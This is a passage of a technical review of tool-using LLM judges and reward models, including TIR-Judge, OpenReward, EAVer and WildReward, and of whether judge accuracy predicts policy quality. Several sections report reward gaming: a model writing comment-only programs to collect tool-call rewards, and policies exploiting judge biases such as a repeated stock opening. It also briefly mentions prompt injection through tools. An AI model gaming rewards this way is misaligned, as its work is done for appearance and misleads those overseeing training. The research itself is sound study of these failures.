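where $J$ is the judge, $r_k$ its reasoning, $c_k$ its code, $I$ the Python interpreter, $o_k$ the output, and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The loop ends when the judge gives a verdict. If a program fails, the judge sees only the last line of the error message, which keeps the trace short.

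In one case, a user asks for a letter to a friend in all capitals, with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge writes a few lines of code that count 58 Os in the first answer and 60 in the second, and find lower-case letters in the second, so it chooses the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B counts in text and gets 23 and 20. It then writes that the second answer has more Os, "(20) compared to Response A (23)", and chooses the second.

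Xu and colleagues exclude the interpreter's output from the training loss so that the judge doesn't memorise exact results. A more basic reason to exclude the output is that rewarding it would credit the judge with text it did not write. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes text generation as a process in which the next state is always the existing text plus the token the model chose, but when the judge uses a tool, the interpreter chooses the output tokens. Themis did benefit from training on its tools' results, but its test cases closely resembled its training data.

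The training set has about 26,000 preference pairs. Some come from human-labelled collections on helpfulness, reasoning, code, instruction following and safety. For the rest, Xu and colleagues had several open models respond to prompts whose answers a program can check, then paired right answers with wrong ones. The judge learns to score single answers, compare two, and pick the best of several.

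The reward combines three checks, each worth 1 or 0:

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \wedge R_f = 1]\big)$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label. $R_t$ is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output follows the required format. The reward is therefore 1 for a correct verdict with error-free code, 0.1 for a correct verdict with faulty code, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

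Xu and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way, so the effect of the 0.1 reward depends on the other traces in the group. If two traces reach the right verdict with clean code, a third reaches it after a syntax error, and a fourth is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.00, +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10. Training then discourages the faulty trace almost as strongly as the wrong one. But if the other three traces are all wrong, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the faulty trace gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had earned 1. A judge that can't yet write working code therefore still learns from its right verdicts, and training favors clean code more strongly once the judge sometimes reaches the right verdict with it.

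DAPO also drops cases in which the sampled verdicts are all right or all wrong. As the method is described, the judge therefore learns nothing about its code from a case it always gets right, even if half the programs it writes for that case fail.

The judge learns when to use code partly from a rule built into its reward. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, it receives the format credit only if it runs no code, so a correct verdict after a harmless calculation receives a reward of 0.1.

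### Learning with and without a teacher

Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the judge. For one, TIR-Judge-Distill, they had Gemini-2.5-Flash write traces with a code interpreter and kept about 10,000 that ended in the right verdict. They trained the judge to imitate these traces before its online training.

TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. It starts with online training, then repeats a cycle:

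1. Sample four traces per case from the current judge.
2. Keep traces with a right verdict, valid format and working code, and of these only one per case, preferring a short trace or one with few calls.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the result by imitation.
4. Train that model online again.

Zero therefore combines online training with rejection sampling fine-tuning, and each cycle returns to the original weights, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

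The table shows pairwise judging accuracy in percent. CodeJudgeBench contains comparisons of programs, and IFBench is the set of constraint-following pairs that Peng and colleagues built.

| Judge | PPE, verifiable | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | 65.7 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
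| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 73.0 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 72.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74.8 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 93.4 | 81.9 | 75.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with code | 78.0 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 90.1 | 80.9 | 74.6 |

Giving the untrained Qwen3-8B a code interpreter raised its accuracy by 0.2 points on PPE's verifiable questions but lowered it on the other five tests. Accuracy fell further when the model scored answers one at a time, dropping from 55.9% to 27.1% on IFBench. After training, the model with the code interpreter gained about ten points on PPE.

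On PPE, Zero beat Distill at both sizes. The 4-billion-parameter Zero judge scored 76.3%, compared with 71.3% for its distilled counterpart and 60.4% for the untrained model. Part of Zero's lead may come from extra online training, because it trains online at the start and again in each of two cycles, while Distill, as described, has one online stage. Gemini's traces did have some value, since Distill beat Zero on IFBench by 3.4 points at the smaller size and 5.4 at the larger.

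### How much of the gain comes from the tool

Online training also improves judges that write only text, so code execution does not account for all of TIR-Judge's gain over Qwen3-8B. To isolate the effect of code, Xu and colleagues trained a text-only version on the same data. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

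Results on the separate parts of PPE fit this pattern. The 8-billion-parameter Zero judge's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 80.8% on instructions with checkable constraints, from 80.2% to 94.0% on mathematics and from 57.8% to 68.8% on programming. It rose by only 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and by 1.2 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More than two-fifths of the average gain comes from checkable instructions, which also feature heavily in the training data. Xu and colleagues removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words or word pieces with a test, but training still covered the same kinds of check.

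Fewer syntax and format errors explain little of the improvement. The untrained model already had rates of only 4.95% for syntax errors and 0.97% for format errors, compared with 1.20% and 0.17% for Zero. Most of the untrained model's programs ran, so its wrong judgments more likely came from choosing the wrong thing to compute or misusing the result.

In a separate arm of the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the judge only by rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which it imitated its own successful tool-using traces, with no online stage. The judge improved modestly, while a single round of online training produced a much larger gain. They conclude that online training is necessary, but they did not test offline training with DPO on both successful and failed traces.

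Gemini-2.5-Flash, a strong model, benefited from code on PPE without TIR-Judge's training, although Google had presumably already taught it to use tools. Its score rose from 74.8% to 78.0%, higher than either TIR-Judge model's. More than half of that rise came from checkable instructions, where its accuracy went from 75.0% to 84.0%. On all five other benchmarks, it did slightly worse with code. Findeis and colleagues had found the same with simple programming problems.

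*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares tool-using and text-only judges and finds no uniform advantage for tools. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, three text-only judges trained to reason scored between 70.4% and 73.9%, and the remaining tool-using or multi-step judges scored lower still. VerifiAgent, which prompts Qwen3-8B to choose a tool for each type of reasoning, scored 60.4%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 69.3% when it simply rated one answer at a time, though the two setups may differ in other ways.

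TIR-Judge's lead in this comparison is also partly due to its base model. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 77.9% on RM-Bench in pairwise judging, above all three text-only judges, which were trained from other base models. You and colleagues list TIR-Judge at 66.7% on JudgeBench and attribute that score to the original paper, but the paper's main table gives 72.0%. At 66.7%, TIR-Judge would be no better on JudgeBench than the untrained Qwen3-8B.

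### Search for long answers

On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, the 8-billion-parameter Zero judge averaged 73.4%, close to the 76.5% of Claude Opus 4, then the leading model. It scored 84.1% on mathematics, nine points higher than Claude Opus 4, but 64.8% on factuality, where Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%. Running Python helps with tasks such as counting letters, but it doesn't let a small judge look up the facts that a larger model remembers, such as dates.

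Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, gave a judge search tools instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to compare long answers that depend on specialised knowledge. The judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv, and the medical literature database PubMed. It reads the results before deciding whether to search again or give a verdict. They prompt it to stop after two failed attempts.

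Human comparisons of such answers are scarce, so Hu and colleagues generated synthetic ones. They sampled a document, had a strong model write a question about it, and had a model answer the question twice, once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one. This produced more than 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, with answers averaging around 600 tokens.

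The table shows percent accuracy on the test pairs. The first four judges received search tools only through a prompt. RM-R1 is the text-only judge that Chen and colleagues trained, and the version shown here was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
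| RM-R1 | 54.2 | – |
| RM-R1, trained further on the same pairs | 68.0 | – |
| OpenReward 7B | – | 91.3 |

Prompting the large models to search raised their scores by 2 to 9 points. Further training without search raised RM-R1 by 14 points, and OpenReward scored 23 points higher still. This 23-point gap is the closest to a controlled measure of the value of search, though RM-R1 had already gone through its own training and uses a different prompt.

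The test favours search because the better answer is, by construction, the one that drew on a document, and the judge can search collections of the same kind. If it finds that document or a similar one, it only has to choose the answer that matches. Themis had a similar advantage on weather questions.

An answer written without the document also isn't always worse. Without search, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the labelled winner in only 33% of the medical pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 36%. Scores that far below 50% mean these models systematically preferred the answer written without the document. They may have been misled by fluent errors, or some of those answers may have been more complete and just as accurate. Hu and colleagues do not report having medical experts check the labels.

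Some pairs contain an obvious clue about which answer lost. In one published example about classifying French literary texts, the losing answer begins by saying that the "provided information does not discuss" the subject. A judge could learn to reject answers that begin this way without checking anything. Such clues can't explain most of OpenReward's result, since RM-R1 trained on the same pairs and would have learned them too.

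OpenReward did less well on benchmarks built by others. It scored 79.4% on PandaLM, a set of comparisons of instruction-following answers, and 77.7% on RewardBench. Hu and colleagues report 72.7% and 68.3% for RM-R1 on the same two benchmarks. But Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% on RewardBench for the RM-R1 judge built from the same base model, which would put it well ahead of OpenReward. A difference in setup could plausibly explain the gap between the two RM-R1 scores. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a study in which minor changes to the software that runs tool-using models flipped their rankings.

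### Paying for the search itself

OpenReward's reward includes a bonus for choosing a suitable tool:

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for a correct choice of tool, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The sign term adds the tool bonus only when the verdict is right, so the total reward is 1.5 for a right verdict after a suitable search, 1 for a right verdict without one, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

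Hu and colleagues tested the effect of removing each part. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching, wrote shorter traces and became less accurate. When they removed the gate and rewarded suitable searches regardless of the verdict, the judge searched far too much, both during training and afterwards. Doubling the bonus made no significant difference.

The gate matters because GRPO scores each trace relative to the others in its group. Suppose all five sampled verdicts on a hard case are wrong, but two of the traces include a suitable search. Without the gate, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the two searching traces get advantages of about +1.22, so the judge learns to search more from a case in which searching did not help. With the gate, all five rewards are zero and the judge does not change.

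However, the gate still allows the bonus to reward searching in easy cases. If all five verdicts are right and two traces searched, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. The advantages are again +1.22 for the searching traces and −0.82 for the others, because standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. OpenReward therefore still learns to search when it would have been right without searching. In contrast, TIR-Judge has no such bonus and discourages using code on chat and safety prompts by withholding most of the reward when the judge does so.

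Rewarding tool calls directly can also lead to calls that do nothing. *CodeDance* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code, and found that rewarding every successful call led the model to write programs containing only comments, which run without errors but compute nothing. TIR-Judge's reward would not detect such a program either, but it gives no extra credit for writing one.

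A judge can also run a real search that has little effect on its verdict. Hu and colleagues present a case on foreign influences in Romanian culture in which OpenReward chose the answer labelled as better and RM-R1 did not. Before searching, OpenReward had already written that the first answer was more detailed. The search returned material on Slavic influences that was consistent with this answer and may have confirmed the verdict, but the judge still gave the greater detail as its reason for choosing it. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an audit of models that use tools to inspect images, which found that many of the tool calls had little causal influence on the final answer. Neither OpenReward nor TIR-Judge comes with a comparable audit, such as one that replaces the results of searches or programs and records how often the verdict changes.

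Three volunteers found OpenReward's judgments more factual than RM-R1's. They rated 30 cases from each of five datasets on a three-point scale, and gave OpenReward an average of 2.83 for factuality, compared with 1.73 for RM-R1.

Hu and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because they expected imitation to tie the judge to fixed sequences of searches. They did not train a version by imitation, so OpenReward does not test that expectation.

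### Tool use learned offline

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., September 2026) describes a factuality checker trained entirely offline on traces that include live searches. The checker reads one long answer, lists its factual claims, and labels each claim supported or unsupported.

EAVer groups claims about the same person, place or event and gives a confidence level for each claim. If confidence is high for the whole group, it labels the claims directly. Otherwise it searches, summarizes the results in a short memo, and uses the memo to label every claim in the group. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the training traces. It was given the correct labels but had to run real searches and work from the results. After filtering, Zheng and colleagues kept 1,447 traces for imitation and, like Xu and colleagues, left the search results out of the loss.

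They then applied DPO to 794 pairs of traces in which only the verdicts differ. They took traces where the trained model had found enough evidence but still mislabelled a claim, and corrected the label to make the preferred version. The DPO loss counts only the tokens that express a verdict:

$$s^M_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. This score replaces the usual log-probability of the whole trace. Text before the first corrected label would cancel anyway, as the shared plans do in EvalPlanner. Later text would not cancel exactly, because it follows a different label in each version, and the mask removes it. The pairs correct mistakes in both directions, about 400 each way, so the model can't lower its loss simply by rejecting more claims.

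Before training, Qwen3-8B labelled 89.7% of unsupported claims as supported on FaStFact-Bench, a human-annotated test not used in training. EAVer cut this to 35.9% and raised macro-F1, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally, from 54.3% to 74.1%. DPO brought a further, smaller improvement on a separate test, VeriFastScore. With a Qwen2.5-7B model, the share of unsupported claims labelled as supported fell from 38.5% to 34.2%, and macro-F1 rose from 71.8% to 72.3%.

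EAVer thus learned to search by imitating fewer than 1,500 examples, and the skill carried over to new data. TIR-Judge gained only modestly from rejection sampling, but its traces came from the judge itself, while EAVer's came from a much stronger model. The rationalization judge of Mahan and colleagues also had a teacher that knew the label, but its accuracy collapsed on unfamiliar comparisons. EAVer may have transferred better because its traces contain evidence from actual searches, whereas the rationalization judge's training data had only explanations written to fit a verdict, though the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. Zheng and colleagues do not report a version trained online or one trained without search.

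The two responses in each DPO pair share the same searches, so the preference stage gives no direct signal about when to search or what to search for. Zheng and colleagues intended this because they wanted to correct verdicts without changing anything else. Offline training on pairs that contrast a useful search with a useless one could in principle teach both, but none of the judges in this section learned from such pairs.

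*AgentV-RL* (2026) combines the two approaches to check solutions to mostly mathematical problems. One agent follows a solution from its premises to its conclusion, a second works back from the conclusion to the question, and both can run Python. Prompting without training beat the base model by up to 2.6 points on one test, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results. As with RewardAgent, part of the benefit came from the checking routine, since a version without Python was significantly better than the base model. Adding Python improved the results further.

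Other judges from 2026 use a wider range of tools. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a reward model to evaluate a web application by using it, without access to the code. *ToE* (2026) describes a system for verifying claims in which GRPO trains only a small neural network. This network chooses the system's next step from eight options, including Wikipedia, fact-checking sites, Reddit, a search for counter-evidence, and stopping.

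### When the evidence is wrong

A tool's result can mislead a judge even when the judge uses the tool properly. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the checker can easily confuse the years. EAVer was right on 85.1% of claims when its confidence was high and 80.4% when it was low, but only 67.3% when it was in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that moderately familiar claims lead to searches too broad to settle the question, whereas obscure names and technical terms narrow the search enough to find an answer.

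More searching does not always help. Without the step that skips searches for confident claims, EAVer made 7.65 searches per answer instead of 4.10 on FaStFact-Bench, and its macro-F1 fell from 74.1% to 72.2%.

Sources may also repeat one another. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains reward models to judge whether the sources behind an answer are independent and how the answer handles conflicts between them. If three news sites copy one mistaken press release, a judge that only tallies sources would count three confirmations instead of one.

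OpenReward also relies on a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which can't confirm anything that happened later and may contradict a correct answer about a fact that has since changed. *Autonomous Research Agents* distinguishes outdated evidence from inaccurate logs of tool calls. A reward still credits a model for retrieving an outdated fact even if the log is accurate. If the log is wrong, the reward credits work that never happened, even if the evidence is current.

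You et al. add that tools expose a judge to prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions that the model then follows. They also warn that later steps can build on an early mistake, so that a verdict looks well supported when its evidence is flawed. They list both as open problems and do not measure how often either occurs.

### Time and cost

Checking every claim separately takes many model calls and searches. SAFE, an earlier fact-checker that Zheng and colleagues tested, can need eight model calls and five searches for a single claim, and averaged 107 searches per answer. VeriFastScore, the most efficient of the older systems with good accuracy, averaged 15.6. EAVer averaged 3.1 because it skips claims it is already confident about and reuses what it finds. Scoring 1,000 answers during a policy's training would therefore take about 107,000 searches with SAFE and about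 3,100 with EAVer.

Searches also take time, and a judge often has to wait for one result before deciding on the next step. You et al. identify this delay as a limit on using tool-based judges in online reinforcement learning, where the policy can't learn from an answer until its reward arrives.

Running short programs seems to be less of a burden. Xu and colleagues report that TIR-Judge takes no longer than text-only judges and is more efficient than the ones they tested. They attribute this to favoring short traces with few tool calls when they selected examples for imitation. Code can also replace a long, unreliable calculation in words, as in the example of the letter Os.

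Training takes more compute than judging. One online stage of TIR-Judge generates roughly 400,000 traces, at eight traces per case and two passes through the data, and the Zero variant has three such stages. OpenReward samples five traces per case, or about 270,000 over two passes, and each trace may contain several searches. EAVer trained on only 1,447 traces and 794 pairs, but producing them also required a paid commercial teacher, traces that were later discarded, and the rollouts from which the pairs came.

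At that scale, live web search would make an online run slow and hard to reproduce, since results change and services fail. OpenReward trains on fixed collections of documents instead. EAVer also used a fixed local index for the searches in its training traces, then switched to Google for testing without retraining the model. It still outperformed the older systems on macro-F1, so a checker can learn to search on a fixed collection and work with live results later.

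## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Almost every result so far concerns static accuracy, but developers mostly want judges in order to improve a policy. Raychev and colleagues cite three earlier studies showing that a reward model's static accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Their own creative-writing experiment, from October 2026, tests the link between the two for generative judges.

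### How training exposes a judge's errors

A policy in training produces more of whatever the judge rewards, whereas the answers in a benchmark are fixed. An error that rarely matters on the benchmark can therefore come to dominate the training data.

Suppose a judge always prefers stories with a certain stock opening, which 1% of the stories in a benchmark have. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such story. If the preference is wrong in half of those pairs, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by about one point. During training, every pair with one such story makes the opening more common. By the time half of the policy's stories have it, the flaw determines the judge's choice in half of all pairs. It affects few pairs again only once nearly all the stories have the opening. A bias toward length can make responses longer in the same way, which is why Wu and colleagues had to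 add length control to Meta-Rewarding.

The DPO loss shows why random and systematic errors can have different effects at the same accuracy. Take a pair of answers, and let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio of the better answer minus that of the worse one. The DPO loss is $\ell_{\text{right}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $\ell_{\text{wrong}} = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it swaps them. Because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, the gradients differ by

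$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ is the direction of weight change that separates the two answers fastest. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on which answers the judge confused. Unrelated mistakes push the weights in different directions and partly cancel, while mistakes that favour the same habit add up.

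Discarding inconsistent verdicts can also let a less accurate judge produce more accurate training labels. Raychev and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the verdicts conflict. For example, one judge might be right in both orders on 60% of pairs and change its verdict with the order on the other 40%. Its accuracy in a single order is 80%, since it is right by luck on half of the inconsistent pairs. A second judge that never changes its verdict and is right on 85% of pairs has higher static accuracy, but 15% of its training pairs are mislabeled, while the first judge supplies fewer pairs, all labeled correctly.

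### Reasoning judges and verdict-only judges as trainers

Raychev and colleagues trained reasoning judges with GRPO and verdict-only judges by imitation. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts, the judge chose between them, and the policy trained on the choices. Every ten steps, the researchers saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. Gold, the 32-billion-parameter reference judge that had labelled the judges' training data, compared stories from different runs and stages.

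They turned Gold's choices into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. If two policies are $D$ points apart, the higher-rated one should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

of comparisons. A lead of 126 points, for example, corresponds to winning about 67% of the time.

The table shows how far the policy trained with a verdict-only judge led the one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. The first lead is based on each run's highest rating, and the second on the average of its five highest. Brackets give 95% intervals.

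| Policy | Judge | Lead at the peak | Lead over the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 [−134 to 49] | −19 [−59 to 25] |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 [43 to 176] | +94 [48 to 134] |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 [−32 to 104] | +24 [−2 to 65] |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 [104 to 239] | +159 [133 to 214] |
| 4B | 4B | +135 [49 to 241] | +141 [93 to 189] |
| 4B | 8B | +41 [−67 to 143] | +25 [−18 to 88] |
| 4B | 14B | +269 [128 to 488] | +193 [134 to 257] |
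| 8B | 4B | +302 [158 to 573] | +243 [189 to 343] |

Policies trained with the less accurate, verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight settings. The exception was the smallest policy, where the interval for the difference includes zero. The mean lead across all eight settings was 126 points, and five of the intervals lie entirely above zero.

The lead was largest for the largest policy. With a reasoning judge, that policy's rating peaked around step 130 of roughly 460, compared with around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and near the end for the two smaller ones. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish that this happened.

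In one run, the judge used for training rated the policy's stories higher as training continued, while Gold, the reference judge, rated them lower. The 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a reasoning judge of the same size, reached a Gold rating of 803 at step 320. By step 460, its Gold rating had fallen to 501, while its rating from the training judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. Only the directions of these changes can be compared, because the two judges' scales are not comparable.

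Policies trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points on average between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for verdict-only judges. A developer can avoid some of this loss by stopping at the right moment, but needs a trustworthy outside evaluation to identify it. Ratings can also swing widely late in a run. At step 450, the policy trained with the reasoning judge was rated 577, and one trained with an untrained version of the same judge was rated 414. Ten steps later, their ratings were 501 and 542.

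Raychev and colleagues also compared judges saved at different points in a single GRPO run. The judge saved after 250 updates had lower static accuracy than the one saved after 300 (79.2% versus 82.3%) but trained a better policy. In one respect this is a cleaner test than the main comparison, because both judges reason and learned by the same method from the same data. However, it covers only one pair of judges, and the result has no uncertainty interval.

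Accuracy did matter when the differences were large. Trained judges are far more accurate than untrained ones, and they also produced higher peaks. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a verdict-only judge of the same size, the peak was 961 with training and 476 without. With a reasoning judge it was 803 with training and 542 without. (Raychev and colleagues fitted these ratings separately from those behind the table, so the levels differ.)

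Making the judge larger also helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. In the ratings behind the table, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating peaked at 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,507) did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,451).

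Moving a policy far from its starting point did not by itself lower its rating. With a verdict-only judge, the peak Gold rating was below 400 when DPO held the policy closest to the reference model ($\beta = 0.1$) and above 1,100 when it held the policy most loosely ($\beta = 0.002$). So, at least as measured by Gold ratings, a judge can remain useful on answers quite unlike the policy's original ones.

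Raychev and colleagues suggest one reason the reasoning judges might train worse models. GRPO rewards only the final verdict, so a judge can learn reasoning that leads to the right labels on familiar stories but fails on new ones. Lai and colleagues showed that training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons worse. Nobody has tested whether poor reasons caused the lower policy ratings here.

### How much depends on the reference judge

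Gold and the verdict-only judges are all Qwen3 models that give verdicts without reasoning, and the verdict-only judges learned to reproduce Gold's labels in Gold's format. This resemblance could account for part of the verdict-only judges' lead. When a policy writes stories unlike those in the training data, a fine-tuned judge may revert to its original model's preferences. If Gold and the verdict-only judges revert in the same way, they would agree more often even if the verdict-only judges were no better at judging writing.

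Raychev and colleagues describe a test for this but have not run it. It would compare Gold with the same model before fine-tuning, on human stories and on stories from early and late in a policy's training. Readers voted only on human stories, so nobody knows how often people would agree with Gold about the policies' stories.

A second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from the highest-rated stage of each run. It compared 40 pairs in each of two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It preferred the story from the run with a verdict-only judge in 17 of 40 pairs when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Across both settings, it preferred that run's story in 42 of 80 pairs, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

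Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and it is compatible with no advantage. It fits poorly with an advantage as large as the one in Gold's ratings. Leads of 135 and 269 points should produce wins in about 68% and 82% of comparisons, or 75% overall, well above the top of the interval. The lead should shrink somewhat, because the researchers picked each run's stories from the point when Gold rated them highest. The second judge also used different criteria and saw each pair in only one order. Even so, the size of the lead seems to depend heavily on the judge. The second judge also belongs to the Qwen3 family and gives verdicts without reasoning, so it can't substitute for human readers.

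A policy can also get a high Gold rating despite an obvious fault. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only run's best stage began with the same line. These stories also repeated more lines than those from the matching reasoning run. The prompt asked for an original story, but a judge that compares two stories written for one prompt cannot detect that the policy opens nearly all its stories the same way.

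The two kinds of judge differ in both format and training, so either the reasoning or GRPO could explain the weaker results. Because no judge in the study was trained with DPO, the results also don't show whether a reasoning judge trained offline, such as STaR-DPO, would train better or worse models than one trained online. During policy training, the reasoning judges used one trace for each order instead of voting over several. Voting over 5 or 16 traces raised their static accuracy modestly, but the researchers decided it required too much extra computation.

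The main comparison has only one training run per setting. The intervals in the table show how much the ratings change when the researchers resample Gold's recorded choices, but they do not include variation between training runs. The static test and the policy ratings also use prompts from the same 1,000 records, so they are not independent samples of what people ask for.

All the main evidence comes from creative writing, where no program can check a verdict. A judge that reasons might keep its advantage in mathematics, where working through a solution exposes errors that a quick verdict misses. The experiment neither supports nor rules this out.

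### Fresh and stored answers in policy training

Whether a policy can exploit a judge depends partly on whether the judge keeps scoring new answers. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to train the same policy with and without this continued scoring. The reward model is scalar, so the result is evidence about training policies but not about reasoning in judges.

WildReward is a reward model trained on users' replies to answers. Peng, Qi and colleagues took conversations from WildChat and had a language model sort these replies into levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit approval. Removing neutral replies left about 186,000 cases. They then trained WildReward to predict the satisfaction level from the conversation and the answer.

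WildReward was used to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 20,000 prompts. In the offline version, the starting model wrote four answers to each prompt, WildReward scored them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In the online version, the current policy wrote eight new answers to each prompt as training went on. The table gives scores on six tests, including scores for a policy trained online with ArmoRM, the scalar model inside RewardAgent.

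| Test | Before training | Offline DPO, WildReward | Online DPO, ArmoRM | Online DPO, WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

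Offline training raised the average by 0.5 points, and online training raised it by 4.5. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to offline training's stored answers, which stop matching the policy as it changes. The number of answers per prompt may also have contributed, since online training paired the best and worst of eight answers and offline training paired the best and worst of four. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap between best and worst is about 2.8 standard deviations with eight answers and 2.1 with four, so the online policy learned from clearer contrasts.

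Offline DPO isn't always this weak. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same Llama model offline with another scalar reward model and nearly doubled its AlpacaEval score, although online training did better in their experiments too.

WildReward trained a better policy than ArmoRM despite scoring lower on RewardBench. ArmoRM scored 90.4%, while WildReward scored 83.6% with 4 billion parameters and 86.0% with 8 billion. WildReward did better on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Its two versions scored 68.6% and 69.7%, compared with 55.8% for ArmoRM. WildReward also led on PPE and JudgeBench. A policy can change its style easily, so a reward model's ability to ignore style may matter more in training than its accuracy on ordinary pairs. This is only a plausible reading, because the comparison covers just two reward models.

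The same work also shows that average accuracy can hide a dangerous error. Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, which can teach a reward model to penalize refusals. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such cases. When they trained the smaller reward model without these corrections, its accuracy on chat, mathematics and code in RM-Bench changed by at most one point. But on harmful requests, it ranked the refusal higher only 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4% with the corrections. They did not use this version to train a policy, but a policy trained with it would probably learn to comply with harmful requests.

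Zhang and colleagues tested their generative judge, Mix-GRM, entirely on stored answers. The judge learned to compare answers on many criteria when the question is a matter of taste, and to solve the problem itself first when the question has a right answer.

To test whether the judge could train a policy, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 general instructions and 40,000 mathematical ones and had GPT-4o mini write five answers to each. The judge compared all ten pairs of answers and gave a point to the winner of each pair. For each instruction, the answers with the most and fewest points became a DPO pair for training a Llama 3 8B policy. They repeated this with four other judges, including RubricRM, which writes a rubric before judging, and FARE, which was trained on 2.5 million examples. The table shows each judge's average accuracy on five benchmarks and the average scores of the policy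 it trained.

| Judge | Static accuracy | Policy: instruction following | Policy: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before DPO) | – | 5.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | 65.2 | 11.1 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1 7B | 70.1 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| RubricRM 8B | 74.7 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| FARE 8B | 75.9 | 12.0 | 45.8 |
| Mix-GRM 8B | 79.4 | 12.1 | 46.4 |

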